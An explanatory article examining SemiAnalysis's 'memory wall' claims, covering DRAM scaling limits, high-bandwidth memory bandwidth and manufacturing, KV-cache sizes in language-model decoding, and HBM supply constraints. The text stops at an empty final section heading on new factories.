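# SemiAnalysis on the memory wall, high-bandwidth memory supply and the limits on AI scaling

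## What SemiAnalysis means by the memory wall

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm run by Dylan Patel, has argued since 2024 that memory chips limit how fast companies can scale large AI models and serve them to users. The firm publishes a newsletter whose longer pieces are free to read at the start, with the rest reserved for paying subscribers. Its *Memory Model*, a separate product, tracks the memory industry factory by factory, with quarterly data for 2022 to 2027 on capacity, yields, demand and prices. The firm markets it to cloud companies, device makers and investors, and a newsletter subscription does not include it.

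The argument appears in four texts. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, September 2024) explains why memory chips have almost stopped getting denser. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, August 2025) covers the specialised memory that sits beside AI processors. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, February 2026) is about a long shortage, though only subscribers can see the forecast numbers. In March 2026 Patel went over the case again in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

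### Cells, capacity and bandwidth

The memory here is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of nearly every computer. A DRAM chip is a grid of cells, and each cell stores one bit with one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor holds a small electrical charge, and the transistor is a switch that connects it to the rest of the chip. A wire along each row, the wordline, turns on the switches in that row, and a wire down each column, the bitline, carries charge in or out. Capacitors leak charge, so the chip must regularly read and rewrite its cells, as often as every 32 milliseconds.

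Capacity is the amount of data a memory can hold. Bandwidth is the amount of data that moves between memory and processor per second, which equals the number of data wires multiplied by the rate at which each wire transfers bits. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) raises bandwidth mainly by adding wires. It is a stack of DRAM dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer) on top of a base die. The stack sits right beside the processor and has a very wide connection to it.

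In the interview, Patel compared how much data HBM and ordinary memory can move across the same 11 to 13 millimetres of chip edge. A stack of HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin processors, has 2,048 data wires, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes per second. DDR5, the ordinary memory of servers and PCs, fits 64 or at most 128 wires in that space, each carrying up to about 8 billion bits a second, for a total of 64 to 128 gigabytes per second. HBM therefore moves 20 to 40 times as much data. The memory cells are nearly the same in both, so every physical limit of the DRAM cell also applies to HBM.

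### An older term for a narrower problem

The phrase "memory wall" comes from the mid-1990s, and it first referred to delay. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, considered a processor that keeps data in a small, fast cache and goes to DRAM only when the cache lacks what it needs. If p is the share of requests that the cache can answer, t_c the cache's access time and t_m the DRAM's, the average access time is:

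t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Wulf and McKee assumed that processors improved by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%. With a cache that handles 99% of requests and DRAM that starts out only four times slower than the cache, the average memory access takes 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. They put the wall at five cycles because about one instruction in five refers to memory. Past that point, a faster processor only spends more cycles waiting for memory.

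*The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique on the website of TU Wien, a university in Vienna, rejects the central step in Wulf and McKee's argument, which is holding the cache's miss rate fixed while everything else changes. Wulf and McKee themselves wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too". The term has lasted longer than the prediction, and in *Bottlenecks to breakthroughs*, Ganesan (2025), an engineer at the American memory maker Micron, describes how AI shifted the worry from delay towards bandwidth, scale and energy.

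### Three claims under one name

SemiAnalysis uses the phrase for three claims that are worth keeping apart:

- Density: DRAM makers can fit few more bits on a square millimetre than they could a decade ago.
- Relative speed: computing power grows faster than the bandwidth that feeds it.
- Supply: the industry cannot make as much memory as its customers want.

In 2024, Patel and colleagues conflated the density and speed claims, moving within a few lines from stalled density to compute outpacing memory. But the two problems can occur separately. In 1994, the speed gap was widening while density grew rapidly, and Wulf and McKee wondered whether engineers could trade space for speed, since DRAM "keeps giving us plenty of the former".

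Memory can also run short when density is still improving. In *Memory Mania*, Patel and colleagues recount how Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8 in the early 1990s. Demand exceeded supply in 1993 and 1994, with most factories running at full capacity. New factories and better yields then turned the shortage into a glut, and prices fell by more than 60%. By contrast, in 2023, long after density improvements had slowed, memory was so cheap that its makers were losing money, as Patel recalled.

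One memory die can have higher bandwidth but lower density than another. SK Hynix, the Korean company that leads in HBM, made an HBM3 die that stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4, according to Patel and colleagues. The HBM3 die still delivers far more bandwidth.

The density claim still helps explain the supply claim. When density doubled every 18 months, a manufacturer could meet rising demand by moving an existing factory to a newer process. Now that density grows more slowly, making more bits increasingly requires more wafers, and therefore new buildings that take years to finish.

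### Why DRAM almost stopped shrinking

According to Patel and colleagues, memory density grew just over 100-fold per decade when growth was fastest, doubling every 18 months, but only about twofold in the last decade. Annual growth fell from 59% to 7%. Logic chips, the kind used in processors, have slowed too, but by the firm's figures their density still grows 30–40% every two years, or 3.7-fold to 5.4-fold per decade.

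The twofold figure probably understates recent DRAM scaling. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's 1c process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a process, two generations earlier, assuming equal manufacturing yield. That is about 30% per generation. At that rate, a doubling would take ten years only if each generation took almost four years, but in mid-2025 SemiAnalysis expected the successor to 1c within one or two years. The 2024 essay's claims that "DRAM doesn't scale anymore" and that new factories are the only way to increase supply both overstate a real slowdown.

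The slowdown has a physical explanation. A capacitor's charge depends on the area of its walls, so engineers had to make it taller as they shrank its footprint. DRAM capacitors are now about 1,000 nanometres tall and tens of nanometres wide, an aspect ratio approaching 100:1. Manufacturers have to etch holes of that shape perfectly straight, pack them tightly without letting them touch, and line each one with several flawless layers a few nanometres thick. Deeper holes also need thicker masks, which are harder to pattern.

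Reading the cell is also difficult. A freshly written capacitor stores about 40,000 electrons at a capacitance of 6–7 femtofarads, which gives roughly one volt. When the transistor opens, that charge spreads over a bitline with a capacitance of more than 30 femtofarads, leaving less than a fifth of a volt. The voltage is even lower if the cell has leaked since its last refresh. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline compares this faint signal with an idle neighbouring line, amplifies the difference to a clear 1 or 0 and writes the value back into the cell.

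Each shrink weakens the signal and also reduces the size of the amplifier that detects it, because amplifiers must fit the bitline spacing. Smaller amplifiers are less sensitive and vary more from one to the next. Finer printing does not solve this problem. Samsung and SK Hynix used extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the most advanced chip-patterning method, in their 1z and 1a processes, but Patel and colleagues found no significant jump in density from it.

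In a later conference report, *Intel 18A Details & Cost, Future of DRAM 4F2 vs 3D*, Patel, Koch and Wong (2025) added two limits that SK Hynix had described. The contact between capacitor and transistor shrinks with the square of the cell's dimensions, and narrower wires have higher resistance, which slows the cell and reduces the signal. Patel, Koch and Wong concluded that today's cell layout would last only until the 1d generation, the one after 1c.

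### The proposed ways out

The nearest remedy is a tighter cell layout. Engineers measure a cell in units of F, the width of the finest line or space in the memory array, and DRAM cells have occupied 6F² for well over a decade. A 4F² cell takes two-thirds of the area, so 50% more cells fit in the same space. (The 2024 essay gave the ideal gain as 30%, which is close to the reduction in area but understates the increase in density.) To fit in 4F², the transistor has to stand upright, with the bitline buried beneath it and the capacitor on top. This shortens the current's path and eases crowding among the contacts, but the structures are deep, narrow and hard to make. The gain also comes only once, because every line needs a space beside it and a flat grid of one-bit cells therefore cannot go below 4F².

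Patel and colleagues still expected the industry to use 4F² for a few generations before anything more radical, and in the interview Patel said that "everyone's roadmap" ran from 6F² to 4F² and then to 3D DRAM. But in October 2026 Micron's president, Scott DeBoer, said publicly that the company would stay with 6F² and develop 3D DRAM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*, Micron saw no meaningful density advantage in 4F² after two decades of research and expected higher costs and complexity.

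DeBoer's central point, as quoted by the Chinese financial outlet 金融界 in *美光总裁称不做4F²架构，将沿6F²路径并开发3D DRAM* (2026), was that capacitor spacing and size set the theoretical limit on density, and that either layout can be adapted to a given capacitor. The Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]'4F²' 두고 갈라진 한·미·중 D램 삼국지… 정공법이냐 우회로냐*, explains that tall capacitors need a minimum gap so that they do not topple or interfere with one another, however little area the transistor takes. If Micron is right, much of the 50% would not be achieved in practice. Micron also plans at least two further 6F² generations after its version of 1d, which goes into volume production in 2027. That contradicts SemiAnalysis's view of where 6F² ends.

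Other makers disagree with Micron. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, said in October that it would launch 4F² server memory by the end of 2026. Nam (2026), in *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance*, notes that yields, shipments and customers' approval remain unconfirmed, and that CXMT cannot buy EUV machines and has been working at roughly 16 nanometres. The last point matters because, if F is 16 nanometres, a 4F² cell covers 1,024 square nanometres, and a rival's 6F² cell is smaller once its own F drops below about 13 nanometres. In 2024, Patel and colleagues had already interpreted CXMT's early interest in 4F² as a sign that it was struggling to shrink F.

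Samsung reportedly found a working 4F² die in April 2026, and observers expect production in 2028. SK Hynix has the layout on its roadmap without a date. Nomura analysts expect neither 4F² nor 3D DRAM to have a material effect before 2028, according to the Chinese reporter 鲍 in *正面回应长鑫4F2突破，美光CTO：3D DRAM“长期更可扩展和成本效益”*.

3D DRAM would build layers of cells on top of one another within a single die, whereas HBM stacks finished dies. Density could then rise with the number of layers even if F stayed the same. SemiAnalysis reserves its detailed analysis for subscribers, but Patel said the change is "very likely going to happen" by the end of the decade or early in the next. Each EUV pass would produce many more bits, but factories would need extensive retooling. 이 also estimates a date of around 2030. On either estimate, 3D DRAM would come too late to add to the memory that AI companies are trying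 to buy now.

Compute in memory addresses bandwidth and energy but not density. A DRAM chip reads far more data internally than it can send out. Opening a row brings about 8,000 bits to the sense amplifiers, but only 256 leave in one operation. Patel and colleagues put the full potential of one 16-gigabit chip at 4 terabytes per second, sixteen times what an HBM die delivers. But their inputs, 32 banks averaging 128 gigabits per second each, give only half a terabyte per second, about twice what an HBM die delivers. The larger figure requires all eight sections of every bank to work at once. The energy argument is stronger, since moving a bit out of the chip takes about 20 times the energy of moving it in or out of the cell.

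The firm liked the idea but doubted that anyone could build good logic circuits in a DRAM process, so it expected the logic to go into HBM's base die. In line with that expectation, Samsung argued at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 for base dies that are made on an advanced logic process and take over the memory controller and some computation (Fireside Alpha, 2026, *Hot Chips ‘26*). SemiAnalysis was less enthusiastic about replacing DRAM outright. It judged ferroelectric memory too expensive and noted that magnetic memory was shipping in megabyte capacities, while AI needs gigabytes.

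### How fast the speed gap is growing

The best recent figures for the speed claim come from Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron. He said at the same conference that compute was growing roughly threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth "more like 2x", so the memory wall was "maybe getting worse". His slides showed bandwidth growing slightly less than twofold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Micron sells HBM and benefits from this diagnosis, but SemiAnalysis had been describing the same trend for two years.

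Over a decade, those rates would multiply compute by 243 and bandwidth by 32, making the gap 7.6 times as wide. The divergence that alarmed Wulf and McKee was much faster. Their rates of 80% and 7% a year would have widened the gap about 180-fold in ten years. Their comparison concerns delay and the newer one concerns bandwidth, but the modern wall is not a continuation of the old one at the same pace.

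Patel and colleagues offer a reason why better hardware has not eased the memory constraint. Nvidia's H100 processor had 80 gigabytes of HBM at 3 terabytes per second, and its GB200 has 192 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second. Each time memory improved, they argue, developers enlarged their models and lengthened the text a model can handle until the memory was full again. They call this a "memory-Parkinson" dynamic, after the law that work expands to fill the time available. This account of developers' behavior is plausible, but it makes the speed claim harder to test, because a model sized to fill the available memory will look short of memory on any chip. Measuring the gap's effect requires a closer look at what a processor reads from memory each time a model produces a word.

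## Why memory limits how models run and train

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the processor works through all the tokens of the prompt at once. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. The memory wall matters most in decode because the processor must reread much of what the chip holds in memory for each new token.

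### One step of decode

In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel and colleagues describe how a model generates each token. The processor reads the model's weights (also called parameters), which are billions of learned numbers, and the KV cache, which holds "keys" and "values" for every earlier token in the conversation. The model compares the new token with the keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then draws on those tokens' values. After computing the next token, the processor appends a new key and value to the cache, so it has slightly more to read at the next step.

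All this reading supports very little arithmetic. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so with 8-bit weights the processor performs two operations for every byte it fetches.

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each occupy 70 GB. They fit on a chip with 192 GB of HBM and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the figures for Nvidia's GB200. Reading them for each token takes 70 ÷ 8,000 seconds, or 8.75 milliseconds, so one user can get at most about 114 tokens a second, however fast the chip computes.

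The cache takes up memory on top of the weights. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, puts the cache of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 327.68 KB per token. It is that large because each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 numbers at 2 bytes a number. A 100,000-token conversation takes about 33 GB. The weights leave 122 GB free, so only three such conversations fit.

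Long conversations also slow each other down. With one, the processor reads 103 GB per step and the maximum speed drops from 114 tokens a second to 78. With three, it reads 168 GB, and each user gets at most 48 tokens a second, or 143 for the chip as a whole. Serving several users in one step, called batching, raises the chip's total output because the processor reads the weights once for everybody, but it must read each user's cache separately.

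DeepSeek-V3 needs only 70.27 KB of cache per token, because it stores one short compressed vector per layer instead of separate keys and values. If the 70-billion-parameter model had a cache that small, a 100,000-token conversation would take 7 GB, and 17 would fit in the chip's memory. Each user would get about 42 tokens a second, slightly fewer than before, but the chip's total output would rise fivefold to about 720 tokens a second. All these figures are upper limits, since they assume perfect use of bandwidth and ignore the memory intermediate results need.

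### Prefill and pre-training

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a chip's speed depends on how many operations the chip performs per byte it reads. Nvidia's R200, the main Rubin processor, can do 33.3 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and read 20.5 terabytes per second, or about 1,600 operations per byte. Decoding for one user needs only four operations per byte of 4-bit weights. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would therefore take a batch of roughly 400 users, not counting the time to read their caches.

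Prefill can be limited by compute rather than memory bandwidth even with a single user, because one read of the weights serves every token in the prompt. SemiAnalysis concludes that HBM is largely wasted on this stage. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) estimated in *Another Giant Leap* that an R200 doing only prefill wastes $0.90 an hour on memory bandwidth it hardly uses. They were writing about Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that Nvidia had announced with 128 GB of GDDR7, a graphics memory that costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. Nvidia may have since switched the chip to HBM. An unconfirmed report, *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill*, describes a new version with 168 GB of HBM4.

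Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, resembles prefill. In the forward pass, the processor reads the weights and stores each layer's intermediate results, called activations. In the backward pass, it reads both again to work out how each weight should change, and an optimizer then updates the weights using its own stored statistics. This data takes up a lot of HBM. But the processor uses each read of the weights for a large batch of tokens, so computing usually takes longer than moving data, and Patel and colleagues accept that training is more often limited by compute.

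### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the balance because the model writes its own training material. In group-relative policy optimization, a common method, the model attempts each question several times, sometimes hundreds of times. A grader scores the attempts, and training then makes the better ones more likely. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) called this "inference heavy", where inference means running a model rather than training it. Using another language model as the grader adds more inference.

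SemiAnalysis later measured the effect by running RL on open models with coding tasks (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026, *RL Systems Mind the Gap*). Some GPUs (the processors that run AI models) generated attempts, and others trained on them. In one run, 192 GPUs generated and 64 trained, and the training GPUs were still idle 30% of the time. In another, with 128 GPUs in each group, they were idle 74% of the time. At the measured rates, keeping both groups busy would have taken four to five generating GPUs for every training GPU.

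RL spends most of its computing on inference, at least in these setups, but it is less clear that memory was to blame. Chen and colleagues point out that the cache limits how many attempts can run at once. That number is the free memory divided by the average length of an attempt, so longer reasoning means fewer attempts. But the experiments also had problems that more HBM would not have fixed. The first run threw away 60% of the attempts it started, mostly because some took far longer than others. In the second, the model solved 55% of the problems on every try and learned nothing from them. A third experiment failed at 960 simultaneous attempts because the account had reached its limit on sandboxes, the isolated environments where the model's code runs.

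### Full memory is not always the bottleneck

In their "memory-Parkinson" claim of August 2025, which also covers the growth of models, Patel and colleagues argued that developers relax their memory-saving techniques whenever a chip with more memory arrives, "so memory is always the next bottleneck". That conclusion does not follow, because a company can fill all the memory it has and still gain nothing from adding more.

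Serving software makes this easy to miss because, by default, it reserves as much memory as it can for the cache, whether or not the model needs it. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that space was useful for four small models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on one H100 with 64 GB of memory. With a smaller batch, the smallest model reached 83% of its top throughput using about 16% of the cache space, and the wait between tokens fell from 74 milliseconds to 14. Running two copies of the model in the freed memory raised total throughput by as much as a third over the original setup. The 13-billion-parameter model needed all the available memory.

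Profiling by Recasens and colleagues supports the bandwidth claim much better than the capacity claim. They found that memory still limits decode at large batch sizes, where engineers had often assumed that compute becomes the limit. The part of the model that reads the cache performs only 0.5 to 1 operation per byte at any batch size, because no two users share a cache. At the largest batches, it used over 90% of the memory's bandwidth, and more than half of its processor cycles were spent waiting for data. The tests used short conversations of about 500 tokens, and longer prompts increased the waiting.

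Patel's later account is also more careful than the 2025 essay. In his March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he said that GPUs in many cases "are not running at full memory capacity". He named four possible constraints: computing speed, network bandwidth, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. Nvidia's products fit this account. The GB300 and R200 both have 288 GB of HBM, but bandwidth rose from 8 terabytes per second in the GB300 to 20.5 in the R200. Capacity does jump with Rubin Ultra, to 1,024 GB.

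The network can matter as much as memory. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token to a few specialist sub-networks, often on different chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated that over ordinary 400-gigabit links, this traffic alone would cap output at 67 tokens a second per user. With the much faster links inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the theoretical cap rises to about 1,200, even if the memory chips are the same.

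Ma and Patterson (2026) of Google, which designs its own AI chips and buys HBM for them, reach a similar conclusion in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. They list memory bandwidth and network delay as the main limits on conventional decode, and add memory capacity as a limit for long contexts, reasoning models and mixtures of experts. Their agreement carries some weight because Google sells neither memory chips nor market research. The sound version of SemiAnalysis's claim is that decode usually runs short of bandwidth, and also of capacity when models are large or conversations are long.

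### Could slower agents use ordinary DRAM?

A wafer yields three to four times as many bits when it is made into ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Dwarkesh Patel therefore asked in the interview why AI agents that work alone for hours, and do not need to answer instantly, couldn't run on slower chips with cheap, plentiful memory.

Patel replied first that nobody wants a slow model. He said Anthropic could probably cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model four- or fivefold by running it at half speed, but doesn't because the most valuable tasks are also urgent. The trade-off he describes is realistic. In the compressed-cache example above, going from one conversation to twelve halves each user's speed and multiplies the chip's output by six. His claim about demand is weaker, since he gave no figures, and Ma and Patterson note that batch or offline work doesn't need low latency.

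His second reply concerned the edge of the chip, or shoreline, where all the connections to memory and to other chips must fit. In the same space along that edge, HBM4 provides 20 to 40 times the bandwidth of DDR5. If DDR5, at 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, replaced each of the eight stacks on a Rubin processor, the chip would have 0.5 to 1 terabyte per second of memory bandwidth. The 70-billion-parameter model would then run at 7 to 15 tokens a second for one user with an empty cache. Ten users with 100,000 tokens each would wait 0.4 to 0.8 seconds for every token. Patel says the extra capacity would go to waste because filling it with more users would mean reading more cache through the same narrow connection.

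Those figures measure bandwidth per millimetre of edge, but Patel said the metric that matters is "bandwidth per wafer". In Ma and Patterson's hardware figures, an HBM4 stack holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, while a DDR5 module holds 64 GB and delivers 51 gigabytes per second. HBM therefore has about 43 times the bandwidth per gigabyte stored. It also needs three to four times the wafer area per gigabyte, so it delivers roughly 11 to 14 times as much bandwidth per wafer.

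That is a large lead over DDR5, but much of it comes from how engineers wire the modules. A 64 GB server module has many chips sharing one set of wires. The 16 GB module of LPDDR5, a low-power DRAM, in the same comparison has the same bandwidth with a quarter of the capacity, which cuts HBM's lead per wafer to about threefold. The R200's HBM4 has 4.6 times the bandwidth per gigabyte of the GDDR7 planned for Rubin CPX. If GDDR7 yielded as many bits per wafer as ordinary DRAM, HBM would provide only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much bandwidth per wafer. GDDR7 is probably less dense, so the true lead is larger. Even so, Patel's argument depends mainly on the shoreline, because a processor has too little edge to connect all the bandwidth that a wafer of cheaper DRAM can supply.

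### Smaller caches and cheaper places to keep them

Patel's point about wasted capacity also assumes that the processor must read the whole cache at every step, which some newer models no longer require. With DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small indexer scores the earlier tokens and the model reads full cache entries only for the best matches. *FlashOffloading* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, gives figures for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. The model stores 95.23 KB per token, so a million-token conversation takes about 95 GB. Each step needs only the index, about 5.4 GB, and 2,048 selected entries, less than 0.2 GB in total. The remaining 90 GB must still be stored, but not necessarily in fast memory.

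Moving the cache out of HBM is called offloading. According to Patel and colleagues, it was already common in 2025, with active conversations kept in HBM, less active ones in ordinary DRAM and rarely used ones on solid-state drives. Bringing the data back is slow because ordinary servers connect their processors through PCIe, which carries tens of gigabytes per second. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports that transfers can take up 99% of the response time, with GPUs drawing only 28% of their rated power.

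Wang and colleagues avoided most of that traffic. Their Huawei chips had 29 GB free for the cache, so a single 512,000-token conversation did not fit, and beyond 32,000 tokens the batch size fell to single digits. They moved the full cache to the server's DRAM and kept only the index and a "hot" set of entries in HBM. The chip fetches any selected entries missing from HBM while it computes on those already there. Decode throughput rose by up to 1.91 times, with no more than 30 milliseconds per token, and prefill throughput by up to 1.38 times. This partly supports Dwarkesh Patel's objection, because ordinary DRAM can hold most of a long conversation without making the model slow, although it cannot replace HBM.

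Cache compression has improved even faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's previous generation of models, whose cache at a million tokens was about 2% the size of a common design's. Their successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), shares cache entries between layers and stores them in 4 bits. This reduces the part of the cache that grows with the conversation to 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of the figure for the company's first model. The table applies each cache size to the 122 GB left over in the worked example.

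| Model whose cache size is used | Cache per token | 100,000-token conversation | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51.6 GB | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 32.8 GB | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95 KB | 9.5 GB | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | about 1,370 |

The last figure, 1,370 users, is slightly too high because the model also keeps a small fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens. But it is far above the batch of about 400 at which a Rubin processor's arithmetic becomes the limit, so memory capacity would no longer be the constraint for conversations of this length.

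This is hard to reconcile with the memory-Parkinson account. HBM per GPU rose from 80 GB to 288 GB in under three years, yet DeepSeek compressed its cache further. The account does fit the model's weights, since V4.1-Flash is considerably larger than its predecessor. DeepSeek-AI still names memory as a bottleneck, along with the computation prefill requires, because agents' contexts keep getting longer.

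Compressing a cache reduces the amount of memory it needs, while offloading moves the same number of gigabytes to ordinary DRAM, which takes less wafer area per gigabyte than high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems support offloading with a link of 1.8 terabytes per second that lets GPUs store their caches in the central processor's DRAM, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* (2026) by the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights. A 33 GB cache could cross that link in about 18 milliseconds if the DRAM were fast enough. TechInsights expects such designs to increase demand for DRAM further.

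## How high-bandwidth memory is made and why supply grows slowly

HBM starts like ordinary DRAM, then goes through several more stages, each of which needs its own machines and ruins some chips.

### From wafer to processor

Patel and colleagues describe the process in *Scaling the Memory Wall*. After building the cells, the manufacturer adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that carry power and signals from die to die. Etching machines cut the holes, and other machines coat and fill them. The manufacturer then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds and etches the back to expose the buried ends of the vias. Next, it puts tiny solder bumps on both faces. The top die of each stack has nothing above it, so it needs no vias and has bumps on only one face.

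Converting a DDR5 line to HBM mostly means installing machines for these steps. TSV tools are the main bottleneck, so the industry now quotes HBM capacity as the number of wafers it can process with TSVs.

The vias also have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack, and refreshing the cells uses a lot of it. In HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, SK Hynix placed power vias all around the die instead of in two groups. This allowed almost six times as many power vias and cut the voltage lost on the way up the stack by up to 75%.

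The manufacturer then stacks 8 or 12 DRAM dies on the base die. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine must position each die to within a few micrometres or less. The stack then goes beside the processor on an interposer, a layer of silicon or organic material with very fine wiring. An HBM3E stack has more than 1,000 wires to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board.

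Mistakes get more expensive at each stage. According to Fireside Alpha, Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni said at Hot Chips that memory makes up about 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPUs, and that one unreliable DRAM die compromises the whole package.

### Two ways to join the dies

Samsung and Micron put a non-conductive film between the dies and bond each new layer with heat and pressure. SK Hynix places all the dies first, melts the solder joints in one heating step, and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, a process called mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF).

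MR-MUF is faster because it does not need a full bonding cycle for every layer. The compound also conducts heat better than the film. Because the process puts less force on the bumps, SK Hynix can add extra ones that carry no signal and only help remove heat. But the lower pressure also does less to keep thin dies flat, so SK Hynix had to find other ways to control warping. Warping is harder to control in stacks of 16, where the dies are about 50 micrometres thick and the gaps are half as large as in stacks of 12. Jaesik Lee of SK Hynix called this the main manufacturing challenge, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026).

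SK Hynix's lead also depended on a single supplier of bonding machines, the Korean company Hanmi. In April 2025, after SK Hynix ordered machines from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers. Patel and colleagues estimated that without them, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. Hanmi sent the engineers back after a small new order from SK Hynix.

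### HBM4 and the wait for hybrid bonding

HBM4 doubles the data connection from 1,024 to 2,048 wires. It also doubles the number of banks, the sections of a die that can work in parallel, from 128 to 256, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected each wire to run slightly slower as a trade-off, at 7.5 billion bits a second, but the wires in Nvidia's Rubin run at about 10 billion.

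The base die also changes with HBM4. Earlier base dies used older transistor designs, but HBM4's is made with the kind of process used for processors. SK Hynix lacks such a process and turned to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Samsung, which wants to move the memory controllers from the processor to the base die, says they occupy 5–10% of the processor's area and that moving them would free enough room for a 10–20% gain in performance (권, 2026, *HBM을 더 똑똑하게” 삼성 vs “더 높게” SK…핫칩스서 격돌*).

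Custom base dies could make supply less flexible. Micron expects them to begin with the next version, HBM4E. Its executive Sumit Sadana said that customers are unlikely to develop every custom product with all three makers, because design and testing cost too much (TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026)). A customer whose only supplier ran short could not simply buy the same part elsewhere.

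Memory stacks have a height limit. Processors are cut from wafers 775 micrometres thick, and a taller memory stack would stick out above the processor beside it. Hybrid bonding would save height by removing the bumps between neighbouring dies and joining their copper contacts directly. But the dies are never perfectly flat, and companies already found it expensive to bond two reliably, let alone 16. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected HBM to go without hybrid bonding "for much longer than most would hope". The standards body JEDEC then raised the height limit from 720 micrometres to 775, which made saving height less urgent.

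So far they have been right. Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025, but Lee said in August 2026 that SK Hynix did not expect it to be ready even for HBM4E, which makes HBM5 the earliest generation that could use it. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that cost and manufacturing problems may delay it further. The industry is also discussing a new height limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for stacks of 20 dies, which would again postpone the need for hybrid bonding.

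### Yield and the wafer penalty

Yield is the share of products that work. If each bond succeeds with probability y, a stack with n bonds works with probability yⁿ. At 99% per bond, a stack of 8 DRAM dies on a base die yields 0.99⁸, or 92%. A stack of 12 yields 88.6% (Patel and colleagues give 87%, which is slightly too low), and a stack of 16 yields 85%. For a stack of 16 to match the yield of a stack of 12, manufacturers would have to cut the failure rate per bond from 1% to 0.75%.

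The formula assumes that failures are independent. Real stacks probably do worse than it predicts, because a slight tilt that is harmless after a few layers can become a defect higher in the stack. Patel and colleagues think the larger losses occur earlier, in making dies that meet the power and heat requirements.

These losses help explain why a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM, a ratio called the wafer penalty. For SK Hynix's HBM3, lower density alone gives a penalty of 1.85 (0.296 ÷ 0.16). Dividing by the 88.6% stacking yield raises it to about 2.1.

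If lower wafer yield explained the rest of the gap, an HBM wafer would produce only 70% as many good dies per unit of usable area as an ordinary wafer for the ratio to reach three, and 52% for it to reach four. Such a large yield difference is possible, but the density figures compare HBM3 with DDR4, while Micron's estimate of about three compares HBM3E with DDR5. Making HBM on an older process than DDR5 would widen the gap further.

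Sreeramaneni said that the wafer penalty grows with each generation (Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026)). More banks working in parallel need more area for data paths, power and TSVs. The extra area allows much higher bandwidth. One HBM3E die can deliver 256 gigabytes per second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die. Micron did not give a separate figure for HBM4, so the size of the increase is unclear.

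Moving 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month to HBM removes that same number from ordinary DRAM production. The penalty is that those wafers yield only about a third of the gigabytes they would have produced as ordinary DRAM. Some reports apply this penalty incorrectly, including SiliconANGLE (2026), which wrote that the move removes the equivalent of 300,000 to 350,000 ordinary wafers a month.

*三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) contains the same mistake, but also a useful forecast. Samsung expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20%. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, ordinary DRAM would go from 80% of them to 70%, a loss of one-eighth. If the total grew by 7%, ordinary DRAM would lose about 6% of its wafers.

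### Why new factories take so long

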